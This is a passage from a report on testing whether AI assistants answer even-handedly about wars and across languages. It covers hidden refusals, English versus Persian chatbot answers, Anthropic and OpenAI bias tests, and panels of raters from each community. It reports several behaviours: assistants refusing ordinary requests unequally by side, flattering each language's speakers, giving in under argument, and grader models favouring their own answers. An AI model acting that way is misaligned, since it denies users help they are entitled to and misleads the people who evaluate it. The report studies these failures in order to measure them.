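Better classifiers and reviewers can't fix this kind of inequality, because a blocking order does what the government intends. Secrecy also makes orders hard to challenge. In July, The Express Tribune (2025) carried a Reuters report in which X said India had ordered it to block over 2,000 more accounts, including two belonging to Reuters. JURIST's *Press freedom group urges transparency* reported that the government denied this. An official said X had acted late on an order from May. Because the orders were secret, readers had no good way to tell who was right.

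Government takedown orders have become routine. The News Minute's *1 takedown order every 68 seconds* reports that Indian authorities issued 195,000 in five months, on all subjects. Verfassungsblog's *Blocked Without Explanation* (2026) describes how some users whose posts X blocked in 2026 received a notice that mentioned a legal demand but gave no explanation.

### Refusals that only the user sees

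When a platform removes a post, the author usually finds out, readers may notice and researchers can collect the evidence. Human Rights Watch could study 1,050 cases because people had screenshots of the removed content. But only the user sees an assistant's refusal. A Palestinian who can't get help with a speech doesn't know whether an Israeli with a similar request got a full draft. If a government told a developer to stop its assistant from discussing a subject, no accounts would disappear, and the average refusal rate across all subjects would barely change.

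Partial refusals are even harder to notice. Someone who asks for a history of a town and gets one that leaves out a massacre there may never realise that anything is missing.

The causes of unequal moderation can all affect assistants. A safety classifier trained mostly on English may misread a dialect. If a developer tells its model never to praise groups on the US terrorism lists, the model may refuse to help a man in Gaza write a thank-you letter to the office that repaired his water supply, but help an Israeli write the same letter.

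A platform hosts other people's words, but an assistant writes its own, so its developer bears more responsibility for any incitement that gets through. An assistant also has more options than keeping or removing a post. It can ask who a leaflet is for, help with most of a request and decline one line, or explain its objection, so guessing is harder to justify.

### English and Persian answers about the war with Iran

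*Lost in Translation*, by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), compares how four chatbots answered the same questions in English and Persian. The ADL is an American advocacy group that fights antisemitism and supports Israel. In March 2026, soon after the US and Israel went to war with Iran, its researchers asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 about the war and about antisemitism. The Jerusalem Post covered the results in July in *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian*.

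The ADL reports 800 responses to eight prompts, with each prompt asked ten times per model in each language, but eight prompts would give only 640 responses. The researchers may have used ten prompts, which would give 800 and explain why the ADL's sample answers include one to a "Prompt 10".

According to one study, every model tested was less willing to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian. One prompt asked whether America's recent behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", a common insult in Persian. In English, Gemini called the word an antisemitic trope, and at least once it refused to answer. In Persian, it mostly discussed national interests and strategy. Neither the refusal nor the Persian answers served the user well. A better reply would identify the slur and then answer the question about American policy.

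This finding depends heavily on how the ADL coded the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro translated the Persian answers into English, and a native speaker checked a random sample of 20 and some of the key quotations. GPT-4.1 then summarised the answers as a starting point, and the researchers read every set, applying what the ADL calls a "Western framework" for identifying antisemitism. The ADL wrote the prompts with a conspiracy-minded user in mind. It does not report how many answers failed.

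By that standard, some reasonable answers may look weak. When asked whether Iran spreads antisemitism, Gemini once answered in Persian that it depends on the definition, but that Iran's conduct would qualify under a widely used one. The ADL presents this as weaker than the English answers, but scholars disagree about that definition, particularly where it covers criticism of Israel. Grok's Persian answers are clearer evidence of a problem. In English, it answered that there was no credible evidence that Trump was a "puppet for the Jews", while in Persian it answered that he wasn't one "in the strictest sense", which partly concedes the claim.

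The gaps in basic information are more convincing because they depend much less on anyone's definition of antisemitism. Claude reported in English that the war had begun on 28 February and that Americans had died, but in Persian it sometimes discussed a war between the US and Iran as a future possibility. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in English and none in Persian. The assistants may have searched the web less often for Persian questions, though the ADL didn't establish the cause.

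The ADL didn't test Hebrew, so its results can't show whether Israelis got better answers than Iranians.

### Separating incitement from political speech

A developer could adapt the Oversight Board's reasoning into a rule for an assistant:

1. Don't refuse because of a slogan or a word of mourning alone.
2. Refuse to write anything that threatens people, calls for violence against them or their expulsion, or celebrates the killing of civilians.
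3. Judge praise by the act it praises, whichever organisation the person belonged to.
4. If the meaning is unclear and the answer would change the decision, ask.
5. When refusing part of a request, identify that part and help with the rest.

Suppose a Palestinian student wants a placard with "From the river to the sea, Palestine will be free", and an Israeli student wants one with Likud's line from 1977. The assistant should design both. If either student asks, it can explain why people on the other side might find the words threatening.

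Then the Palestinian student asks to add "by any means necessary" and a paraglider, which recalls how some attackers entered Israel on 7 October. The Israeli student asks to add "Make Gaza a parking lot", a comment that Instagram left up after a user reported it. The assistant should refuse both additions, because each turns a political claim into support for killing people.

Requests about mourning are harder to judge. A woman in Jenin might ask for a death notice for her brother, "the *shahid*" (martyr), whom soldiers killed. The assistant should write it without asking whether he was a fighter, just as it wouldn't question an Israeli widow about her husband's service. If the woman says he died attacking a bus and wants the notice to praise the attack, the assistant can still write about him as a brother, but it should leave out praise for the attack. The same applies to requests from admirers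 of Baruch Goldstein, an Israeli settler who shot dead 29 Muslim worshippers in Hebron in 1994 and whom some Israelis also regard as a martyr.

The third point in the rule departs most from Meta's approach. The Board's signals of violence apply only to people on Meta's list, so a portrait with a rifle can count against a dead Hamas member but not against a dead Israeli soldier. An assistant that judges a text by what it celebrates can treat the two portraits alike. It should still refuse to celebrate either man's killing of civilians.

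One reason to keep a list anyway is that American law forbids "material support" to listed terrorist organisations. BSR accepted that Meta had to comply with such laws. Human Rights Watch argues that, as far as is publicly known, they don't require Meta to keep listed groups off a free platform. Even read strictly, the law is a better reason for refusing to work for Hamas than for refusing to help a student write about Hamas.

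Some of the Board's minority would probably object that a rule like this lets through thousands of mild texts that together make violence seem normal. That could happen, and nobody has good data on how large the effect is. Limits on mass production, like those for op-eds, would help.

The rule also depends on recognising threats that contain no violent words. Many Israelis, for example, would hear "Go back to Poland" as a demand that Jews leave the country. Every conflict has phrases like this, and a developer will usually need people from the threatened community to point them out.

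## Testing whether a model is even-handed

Testers compare an assistant's answers to paired prompts, which are two requests that differ only in the side they favour, because a single op-ed can't show whether the assistant is neutral.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a test of political bias. Both tests focus on American politics, and neither company has published separate scores for each language, so the tests would not detect a model that backs Greece in Greek and Türkiye in Turkish. Much of the method would still work for testing whether a model is even-handed about a war.

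### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic takes a political topic, such as healthcare, and writes two versions of a request, one favouring the Democrats' policies and one the Republicans'. The request might be for a persuasive essay, a funny story or the research that backs up a position. Combining 150 topics with nine types of task gives 1,350 pairs. The model answers each prompt in a fresh conversation, and a grader model scores the answers on three criteria.

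The main criterion is even-handedness, which means the two answers should have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model does badly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The grader also checks whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused either request.

Refusals need their own score because refusing both sides can look fair, as it did in the test by Abboud and colleagues. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) includes a grading prompt, modelled on Anthropic's, that instructs the grader to treat two refusals as consistent.

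In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. A high rate isn't always a good sign, because someone who wants a campaign speech may not want counterarguments in it. The overall rate also doesn't show whether a model adds counterarguments equally often to both parties' speeches.

### The scores so far

| Model | Published | Even-handedness |
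|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | 97% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | November 2025 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | 99% |

The November 2025 comparison between companies is rough because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. A system prompt can change political answers, so GPT-5's score of 89% may not be what ChatGPT would have scored.

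The April scores come from Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), which also announced a broader outside review of how Claude handles free expression, including political conversations. The 99% comes from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), as reported in The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, checked five Anthropic pages and found none that gave the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that run.

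Even if the 99% is exactly right, it is weak evidence about any one topic. The test has 150 topics with nine pairs each, one for each type of task, and Anthropic weights all pairs equally. A war would be one topic, so a model could fail all nine pairs about it and still score 99%.

The Stochastic Parrot also ran 36 pairs of its own, with graders from outside Anthropic. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each passed on 34 to 36 pairs, which is consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from 82% to 100%. The site's repeated runs of single requests were more informative. GPT-6 Luna declined the Republican version of an email to a neighbour in 7 of 10 tries and the Democratic version in 1 of 10, so a tester who tried each version once might easily have got help with both.

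### A model that grades its own maker

In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers and those of rival models for even-handedness. It may have given higher grades to answers in its own style. Anthropic also trains Claude towards a particular idea of even-handedness, so Claude's grades may not reflect faults that this idea leaves out.

Anthropic responded to the first worry by having other models grade a sample. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 92% of cases and with Claude Opus 4.1 in 94%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 also scored Gemini and Grok above itself, which is hard to explain as simple favouritism.

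The graders disagreed most over Llama 4. Anthropic read the disputed answers and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer merely said that the issue was complex, or in which the model had argued one side's case noticeably better. Anthropic concluded that GPT-5 was too lenient, not that Claude was too harsh, but it makes Claude and so has an interest in that conclusion.

Amayuelas and colleagues measured self-preference by having three models grade the same answers, including some that each grader had written. Cohere's Command-A rated its own pairs of answers as even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two graders did. For Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, the difference was within half a point. Self-preference is therefore a risk with some graders and negligible with others, so a tester has to check the grader they use. The study didn't test a Claude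 model as a grader.

Graders who pass most pairs can also agree often by chance. On the same 2,419 pairs, Gemini passed 85.9% and GPT-5.4-mini passed 97.2%. Their scores imply that they agreed on about 88% of pairs, but two graders passing pairs at random at those rates would have agreed on about 84%. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.28. Anthropic's post doesn't correct its 92% agreement figure for chance. The six models in its test passed about 90% of pairs on average, so graders passing pairs at random at that rate would agree on about 81%.

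The researchers then read 12 of the pairs on which Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini disagreed, and sided with Gemini on 11. In these pairs, the tested model had nominally answered both requests, but for one side it had changed the subject, rebutted each argument it gave or surrounded the case with disclaimers. GPT-5.4-mini had counted any substantial text as help. Someone testing a model on a war should expect many answers like these, because a model can write 500 words in response to each side's request and still argue for only one side.

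Two models can also agree because they learned from much the same text and make the same mistakes. When people disagree about a war, they may disagree on the same points as the two communities, so the choice of human judges matters a lot.

### OpenAI's five forms of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts. OpenAI chose 100 topics, largely from the platforms of the main American parties, and wrote five questions on each: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, one emotionally charged liberal and one emotionally charged conservative. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative one describes an invasion and asks why the army isn't stopping it.

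GPT-5 grades each answer for five forms of bias. They aren't specific to America, as these invented examples show:

| Form of bias | What it could look like in a war |
|---|---|
| Dismissing the user's viewpoint | Putting a Palestinian user's word "Nakba" in scare quotes |
| Escalating | Answering an angry question about shelling with angrier words about the enemy |
| Giving political opinions as its own | "I think the islets belong to Korea" |
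| One-sided coverage | Explaining Greece's case in the Aegean and leaving out Türkiye's |
| Refusing without a good reason | Declining to discuss Srebrenica |

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions, worse on charged ones, and worst on charged liberal ones. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote didn't score 0.

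OpenAI's method has an advantage over paired comparison in a conflict, because it judges each answer separately against a standard. If a model flatters Greeks and Turks equally, its two answers may be equally helpful and pass a paired comparison. OpenAI's grader should mark both down for escalation or one-sided coverage. However, the grader is again the company's own model, and in this case GPT-5 graded GPT-5.

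OpenAI began with US English, then tried other regions, and reports that the main forms of bias are "consistent across regions". That would make the five categories useful elsewhere, but it doesn't show that people in each region get equally unbiased answers. For example, one-sided coverage could be the most common fault in both Hebrew and Arabic, while the average bias score was 0.02 in Hebrew and 0.10, five times worse, in Arabic.

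OpenAI also estimates that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If fewer than one response in 10,000 concerned the Aegean, all of those could be slanted without pushing the total above 0.01%. The test also left out answers that rely on web search, which people need most when a war changes daily.

### How far language moves a neutral answer

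Amayuelas and colleagues ran the largest test so far of whether a model's standard of neutrality changes with the language. They tested 11 models from five countries on 14 topics in 16 languages and collected about 74,000 passages.

Each model wrote ten passages arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten neutral ones, for every topic in every language. Suppose the topic is AI regulation and the language is Greek. Software turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A simple statistical classifier learns to tell the ten passages for regulation from the ten against it, then scores each neutral passage from −1 (reads like the case against) to +1 (reads like the case for). The average of the ten scores, after some standardising, is the model's "neutral point" on AI regulation in Greek.

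The design is clever because it doesn't require a definition of the political centre. The model writes the texts that mark both ends of the scale, in the same language, and the test measures only where its supposedly neutral writing falls between them.

They then worked out how much of the variation in scores goes with each factor:

| Source of variation | Share of all variation | Share of systematic variation |
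|---|---|---|
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% | 26% |
| Anything that involves the model | 1.4% | 12% |
| Differences among the ten neutral passages | 88.0% | not counted |

Language therefore accounts for about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. A user who dislikes the slant of an answer in Thai will see little change by switching to another company's model.

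Almost all of the language effect depends on the topic, with hardly any fixed lean across topics. On public transport, Portuguese and Chinese answers are 1.2 units apart, in the same direction for all 11 models, but on most other topics the gap is smaller or reversed. The widest gap, 1.67 units, is between Arabic and Japanese on democracy. A developer can't correct this by shifting every Arabic answer in the same direction, and a test that averages over topics will miss most of it.

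The ten neutral prompts behind the 88% figure asked for different things. One might request a news article on climate change and the economy, and another a report on climate technology. Removing nearly all the randomness from how five of the models chose their words only lowered their figure from 87.3% to 86.8%, so chance in generating the text doesn't explain the variation. The researchers attribute it to the wording of the prompts. That's probably mostly right, but at most 45% of the variation comes from particular prompts that shifted all the models alike, and the parts of the prompt that the researchers varied on purpose explain only 6%. Some of the rest may be measurement noise, since people's ratings of individual passages correlated with the classifier's scores at only 0.34, compared with 0.64 between two people. Averages for a whole topic correlated much better (0.51 to 0.77).

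However, even swapping one near-synonym for another, such as "about" for "regarding", moved the neutral point by 0.163 units on average. Changing the language moved it by 0.284 units, and changing the model moved it by only 0.085.

Translation is the study's weakest point. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the prompts once into each language, and all 11 models got the same translations. If the Japanese phrase for "democratic governance" has a less positive connotation than the English one, every model would shift in Japanese, and that shift would look like an effect of language. The models' patterns do resemble each other (the average of ten predicts the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61), but shared translations could cause some of that resemblance. According to the study, a different translation would have to change the results considerably more than swapping synonyms does to explain the whole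 effect. A second, independent translation would settle the question, but the study doesn't include one.

They also graded 12,318 pairs of one-sided passages with a prompt based on Anthropic's. The grader, Gemini 3 Flash, failed 14.5% of the pairs, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60% to 75% passed. When it found an imbalance, the tested model had nearly always given more help with the case for the position than with the case against. The tested models also refused to write the case against almost three times as often as the case for.

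The topics are policy issues rather than wars, and even "military" and "nationalism" don't name a country. The languages include Greek, Turkish, Russian and Arabic, but not Ukrainian or Hebrew. Chupilkin's audit of answers about Ukraine suggests that the finding probably extends to wars, but the 62% figure may not apply to them.

The neutral point would also be awkward to use in a war, because it depends on the ends of the scale. If a model argues the Ukrainian case weakly in Russian and strongly in Ukrainian, the same neutral paragraph can get different scores in the two languages.

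### Crossing side with language

Testing a model on a conflict requires varying both the side and the language. For the Aegean dispute, each item becomes four prompts, which ask for the Greek or the Turkish case, in Greek or in Turkish. All four are plausible requests, since a Turkish student, for example, might want the Greek case to prepare for a debate.

Graders then score how good the help is, say from 1 to 5. Let *h* be the mean score for one side's requests in one language. The gap in that language is:

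*gap = h(side A) − h(side B)*

Here are three invented models:

| | In A's language: help for A, help for B | In B's language: help for A, help for B | Gaps | Pooled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters both sides | 4.6, 3.8 | 3.9, 4.5 | +0.8, −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Favours A | 4.6, 3.8 | 4.5, 3.8 | +0.8, +0.7 | +0.75 |
| Is worse in B's language | 4.6, 4.5 | 3.5, 3.4 | +0.1, +0.1 | +0.1 |

The model that flatters both sides gives each community better help with its own case than with the other's. It would still pass a test that pools the languages, because its average gap is only 0.1. Someone who reads only one language would correctly find the model biased towards that language's speakers.

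Two numbers separate the problems:

*lean = (gap in A's language + gap in B's language) / 2*

*flattery = (gap in A's language − gap in B's language) / 2*

The flattering model has a lean of 0.1 and a flattery score of 0.7. The model that favours A has a lean of 0.75 and almost no flattery (0.05). The third model has hardly any lean or flattery, but it gives B's speakers worse help whichever side they ask about. Their complaint is also fair, and it needs a different fix. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that output quality varies by language.

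A tester should therefore report all four means, and could require every gap to stay within, say, 0.2. Adding English, or another language that belongs to neither side, helps show which language's answers have shifted. Where both communities speak the same language, as in the blockade of Qatar, the tester can instead vary who the user claims to be.

This design also removes one kind of grader error. If the grader takes 0.3 off everything in Turkish, both Turkish means drop by the same amount and the gap between them doesn't change. But if the grader favors the Turkish case more when reading it in Turkish, the test will show flattery where there was none, or hide some that exists. One check is to take a good essay for each side in each language, delete its best argument, and see whether the grader takes off about the same amount every time.

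The prompts need as much care as the grading. Fluent speakers should check them, and the tester should get a second, independent translation of at least some, to show how much the results depend on particular phrases. The prompts should also resemble real requests. In a week of conversations on its consumer app, Anthropic found that only about 0.01% of American conversations included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. People more often asked where candidates stood. In a war, people probably ask "what does each side want?" more often than "who is right?", so a test made up mostly of demands for a verdict would measure how the model handles unusual requests.

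How many prompts are enough? If the difference in score between the two answers in a pair has a standard deviation of one point, 25 pairs give a margin of error of about ±0.4 on each gap, and 100 pairs give about ±0.2. The findings of Amayuelas and colleagues point to similar numbers. When they split the ten neutral passages for a single model, language and topic into two groups of five, the two results correlated at only about 0.4. Their variance shares imply that with *n* differently worded prompts:

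*reliability ≈ 12 / (12 + 88/n)*

Reaching 0.9 would take about 66 such prompts, for each language and each topic.

### When the evidence is unequal

Suppose one user asks for the evidence that Russian troops killed civilians in Bucha, and another asks for the evidence that Ukraine staged the scene. The model can cite witness accounts, satellite images and forensic findings for the first user, and allegations by Russian officials for the second. If a grader requires equally strong evidence in both answers, honest answers will fail. The model could pass only by inventing evidence for the second user or withholding it from the first.

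Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* mentions studies in which models that focus on accuracy appeared biased because the facts on a contested issue supported one side. This may affect a few topics in American politics, but it can affect the central ones in a war, so training a model until it agrees equally with both sides will probably make it less truthful.

A tester can allow for unequal evidence by having experts on the conflict write the best honest answer to each request and scoring those answers too. Suppose the best honest op-ed scores 4.8 for side A and 4.0 for side B, because A has the stronger case. In A's language, the flattering model scored 4.6 for A and 3.8 for B. This gap of 0.8 matches the gap between the honest op-eds, so the model showed no bias there. In B's language, it scored 0.9 below the honest op-ed for A and 0.5 above the one for B, probably because it exaggerated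 B's case. The model's pooled lean was 0.1, but subtracting the honest gap of 0.8 gives −0.7, a clear lean towards B.

The flattery score stays at 0.7 because the gap in evidence between the two sides is the same in both languages and cancels out. That makes it the safer score to publish when people can't agree on how strong each side's case is.

The test also needs direct checks on accuracy. The grading prompt that Amayuelas and colleagues print lists accuracy among the things to consider in an explanation. For an argument, it lists evidence and persuasiveness, and describes strong evidence as specific. A made-up statistic is specific, so a model might raise its score by lying. Three additions would help:

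1. Ask factual questions that have known answers, in every language, and count the correct ones.
2. Ask questions that assume a falsehood, with as many falsehoods that suit A as suit B, and count how often the model corrects them.
3. Check the claims in essays and speeches, and cap the score of any answer that contains an invented fact.

For the second of these, the prompts on Ukraine might include the claims that Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre and that the "Ghost of Kyiv" was a real pilot. Suppose a model corrects Russian falsehoods 95% of the time in Ukrainian but 75% of the time in Russian, and Ukrainian falsehoods 70% of the time in Ukrainian but 90% of the time in Russian. Its overall rates for the two sides would be 85% and 80%, which looks even-handed. But it would be much more likely to leave people believing their own side's falsehoods than the other side's.

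Testing a model on equal numbers of falsehoods from each side measures whether it is equally willing to correct both. It doesn't imply that both governments lie equally often. To measure how much false information people come across, a tester would need a sample of the claims in circulation, which might be very lopsided.

### Longer conversations

Anthropic's test covers only one answer to one short prompt, which Anthropic lists as a limitation. People living through a war may talk to an assistant for an hour, get angry and argue back, and a model that starts out fair can give in. In the test by Alali and colleagues, one opposing argument was sometimes enough to make a model do so.

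Anthropic's other election tests suggest that long conversations are harder for models than single prompts. In April, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately to 100% and 99.8% of 600 single prompts about elections, half of them harmful. In simulated conversations where someone tried step by step to run an influence campaign, they responded appropriately 94% and 90% of the time. The tasks differ, so length may not explain the whole drop. These conversations tested misuse, but simulated conversations would also work for testing even-handedness.

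For a conflict, a tester could write a six-turn script with a version for each side, in each language:

1. The user asks a neutral factual question, such as how many people died in an airstrike.
2. The user reveals which side they are on.
3. The user asks about the strike again in that side's loaded terms.
4. The user insists on a false claim that suits their side.
5. The user asks for help with a speech.
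6. The user repeats the question from the first turn.

The model's last answer should match its first. The script should apply pressure without adding evidence, because a model that changes its answer in response to a new forensic report is behaving well. It also helps to calculate the gap at every turn, since a model whose gap grows from 0.1 to 0.9 over six turns would pass a test that stopped after the first.

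Fixed scripts make the two sides easy to compare, but they are stilted, and a later line may not fit the model's previous reply. Another model can play the user and respond more naturally, but the conversations will then differ for many reasons besides the user's side, so the tester needs many more of them. The tester also needs to check the simulated users. If the Greek user is calm and the Turkish user is a fanatic, the assistant may treat them differently because of the fanaticism rather than the side they are on.

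Testers should run all of this on the finished product, with its system prompt, web search and memory switched on.

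## Having both communities judge the answers

A grader can compare the length and evidence of two answers about the Aegean, but only Greeks and Turks can tell a developer whether an answer states their case as they would. The developer can recruit people from both communities to rate answers. Their ratings are easy to misread, because people on opposite sides of a conflict often see different things in the same text.

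### When both sides complain

Complaints from both sides don't show that coverage is about right, though editors sometimes argue that they do. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) shows why. In the study, 144 Stanford students watched the same 36 minutes of American network news about the 1982 massacre in Beirut, where a Lebanese militia killed civilians in two Palestinian refugee camps. Much of the news was about whether Israel was responsible. Of the students, 68 were pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab and 49 had mixed or neutral feelings.

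| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each side thought the programmes favoured the other. The two sides disagreed about what the programmes contained, and even after the researchers adjusted for that, the two sides still disagreed about whether the programmes were fair. Someone who thinks the truth is nearly all on one side will find a balanced report unfair, even if they describe its contents accurately.

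The two partisan ratings average 4.8, almost exactly "fair", but that doesn't show the coverage was fair. The neutral students thought it leaned against Israel. The researchers suspected that these students leaned towards Israel themselves, and the better-informed neutrals gave ratings about midway between those of the partisans. Nobody had an independent measure of fairness to check the ratings against.

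The effect has held up well since. *The Hostile Media Effect* (Krismer, 2020) combined 46 results from 23 studies and found that the two sides' ratings differed by 0.67 standard deviations on average (95% interval 0.42 to 0.93). *In the Eye of the Beholder* found the same effect with photographs. Supporters of Israel and supporters of the Palestinians each thought a balanced series favoured the other side.

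It isn't inevitable, though. Vallone and colleagues also phoned 160 American voters just before the 1980 presidential election, and two-thirds of them thought the media had been fair. People need to care a lot about the issue to see bias, and people in a war zone usually do.

Both sides can complain about a mildly slanted answer as well as a fair one, so a developer needs a baseline. One option is to have experts from both communities write a reference answer that they agree is fair, and mix it in with the model's answers. Suppose raters score each answer from 1 (biased against Greece) to 9 (biased in its favour). Greek raters give the reference 3.5 and Turkish raters give it 6.5. If the model's answer gets 3.4 and 6.6, it is doing about as well as the experts. If it gets 4.9 and 7.9, both panels think it is more favourable to Greece than the reference is, which is good evidence of a slant.

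### Recruiting and protecting raters

Two panels may not be enough. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes an online project with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The researchers put Palestinian citizens of Israel in a separate group because these participants might not fully identify with either of the others. For the war in Ukraine, a developer might want separate groups for Ukrainians who speak Russian at home and for Russians who oppose the war.

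The developer needs to recruit dissenters deliberately. If 10% of a community dissents, a random panel of 50 will include about five dissenters, too few to learn much from. The developer can recruit 30 more, report all the dissenters' ratings separately, and give those ratings a combined weight of 10% in the community's average.

People who have fled are usually easier to reach and safer to ask than people who stayed, but they aren't substitutes for them. A Russian who left for Tbilisi in 2022 probably has different views from her brother in Moscow. The ratings from people who left and people who stayed should go in separate columns.

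Activists are the easiest people to recruit, and they will probably find the most bias. In the Beirut study, students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about the conflict saw more bias against their own side. A small minority of volunteers may also cast most of the ratings, as *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found for Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X. Paying people to rate a fixed number of randomly assigned answers avoids this and stops them from hunting for answers to vote down. Konya and colleagues suggest phone and in-person interviews to reach refugee camps and villages with poor internet access.

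Rating answers can put people in danger. A man in Moscow who marks an accurate answer about Bucha as fair could be creating evidence against himself. Konya's team had people take part anonymously, limited the personal details it collected, and published no separate figures for each side. A developer should also keep payment records apart from ratings and withhold results for very small groups. In some places it shouldn't recruit at all. It should tell raters beforehand that they may read about atrocities, and pay them in full if they stop.

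People from both sides should check the instructions in every language before anyone starts rating. A disagreement in Konya's project shows why. Israeli Jewish participants said that justifying the attack of 7 October 2023 would cross a red line. When Israelis and Palestinians discussed this, some worried that the red line would rule out any talk of why the attack happened. They agreed that a justification claims the attack was morally right, while an explanation only says what caused it. Raters could use the same distinction, so that they don't mark down an answer for excusing an army's actions when it only explains the army's motives.

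### What to ask them

The same person can answer yes to "Is my side's view stated as I would state it?" and no to "Is this answer fair?", or the reverse. A Turkish rater might find Türkiye's case perfectly stated and still call the answer unfair because it gives Greece's case equal space. Another might call the answer fair but say it leaves out the argument most Turks find strongest. The second complaint is much more useful to the developer, who can add the missing argument.

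Only people who hold a view can say whether an answer states it well, so Turkish raters shouldn't judge the wording of the Greek case. A dissenter should judge how the answer describes her own view, not her government's. Asking raters whether an answer states their view well also suits narratives better than facts. A man who believes that Ukraine staged the Bucha killings would state that as a fact, but an assistant shouldn't.

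Raters should mark the sentence they object to and say whether they think it is false, loaded or misleading. Claims that a sentence is false should go to someone who can check them. Raters should also say what the answer leaves out, because people can approve an answer without noticing the gap. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, warns that combining ratings from opposing sides doesn't correct this kind of bias.

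Having a model predict what each community would think would be cheaper than asking people, but the predictions may be inaccurate. In one experiment from *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), a model replaced loaded words in left-leaning articles to make the articles seem fairer to conservatives. Conservative readers rated the new versions as no less biased, and the model had overestimated how much the changes would matter. If a model's predictions are wrong about American conservatives, who appear often in its training data, they may well be worse for villagers in southern Lebanon.

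### Bridging

After collecting the ratings, the developer has to combine them. A simple average favours the larger group, whereas bridging favours answers that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

Community Notes is the best-known example. Users write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The core of the system predicts each rating like this:

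*predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n*

Here *μ* is the overall mean, *i_u* is how generous the rater is, and *i_n* is how helpful the note is regardless of viewpoint. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, *f_u*, by the note's, *f_n*, so it is positive if they are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The system finds the values that best fit all the ratings, which lets it infer who is on which side from who rates the same notes alike, without any labels.

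If only one side likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for most of its support and *i_n* stays low. The core model marks a note as helpful when *i_n* reaches 0.40, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).

Suppose a developer applies this model to two answers about the Aegean, with 90 Greek raters at a viewpoint of +1 and ten Turkish raters at −1. The general mean is 0.4 and no rater is especially generous.

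| Answer | Greek approval | Turkish approval | Overall approval | *f_n* | *i_n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues Greece's case | 100% | 10% | 91% | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Explains both cases | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0 | 0.45 |

For the one-sided answer, the model predicts a rating of 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.45 = 1 from Greek raters and 0.4 + 0.15 − 0.45 = 0.1 from Turkish raters, which matches their actual ratings. A simple vote would choose this answer. Bridging instead chooses the answer that explains both sides' cases, the only one to reach 0.40.

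The real system is stricter, because it pulls scores towards zero until a note has many ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that this is like starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. This lowers scores more when the groups are unequal in size. With the same penalties and the other terms held fixed, the answer that explains both cases would score 0.41 from 50 Greeks and 50 Turks, but only 0.36 from 90 Greeks and ten Turks, because with so few Turkish raters the model attributes some of the approval to a Greek viewpoint. With 900 Greeks and 100 Turks, the score would be 0.44.

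A developer who has recruited the panels knows which group each rater belongs to, so they can use a simpler score, the approval rate in the group that likes the answer least. This score is 10% for the one-sided answer and 85% for the other, regardless of group size. Konya and colleagues used both methods to select statements. The simpler score is easier to explain to suspicious participants, but the Community Notes model can find divisions that nobody thought to list.

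### Community Notes in wartime

X publishes few of the notes that people write about wars. Andreou and Sirivianos analysed 2.3 million notes from a June 2026 release of X's data:

| Topic | Notes | Share published |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 80,515 | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 38,589 | 12.6% |
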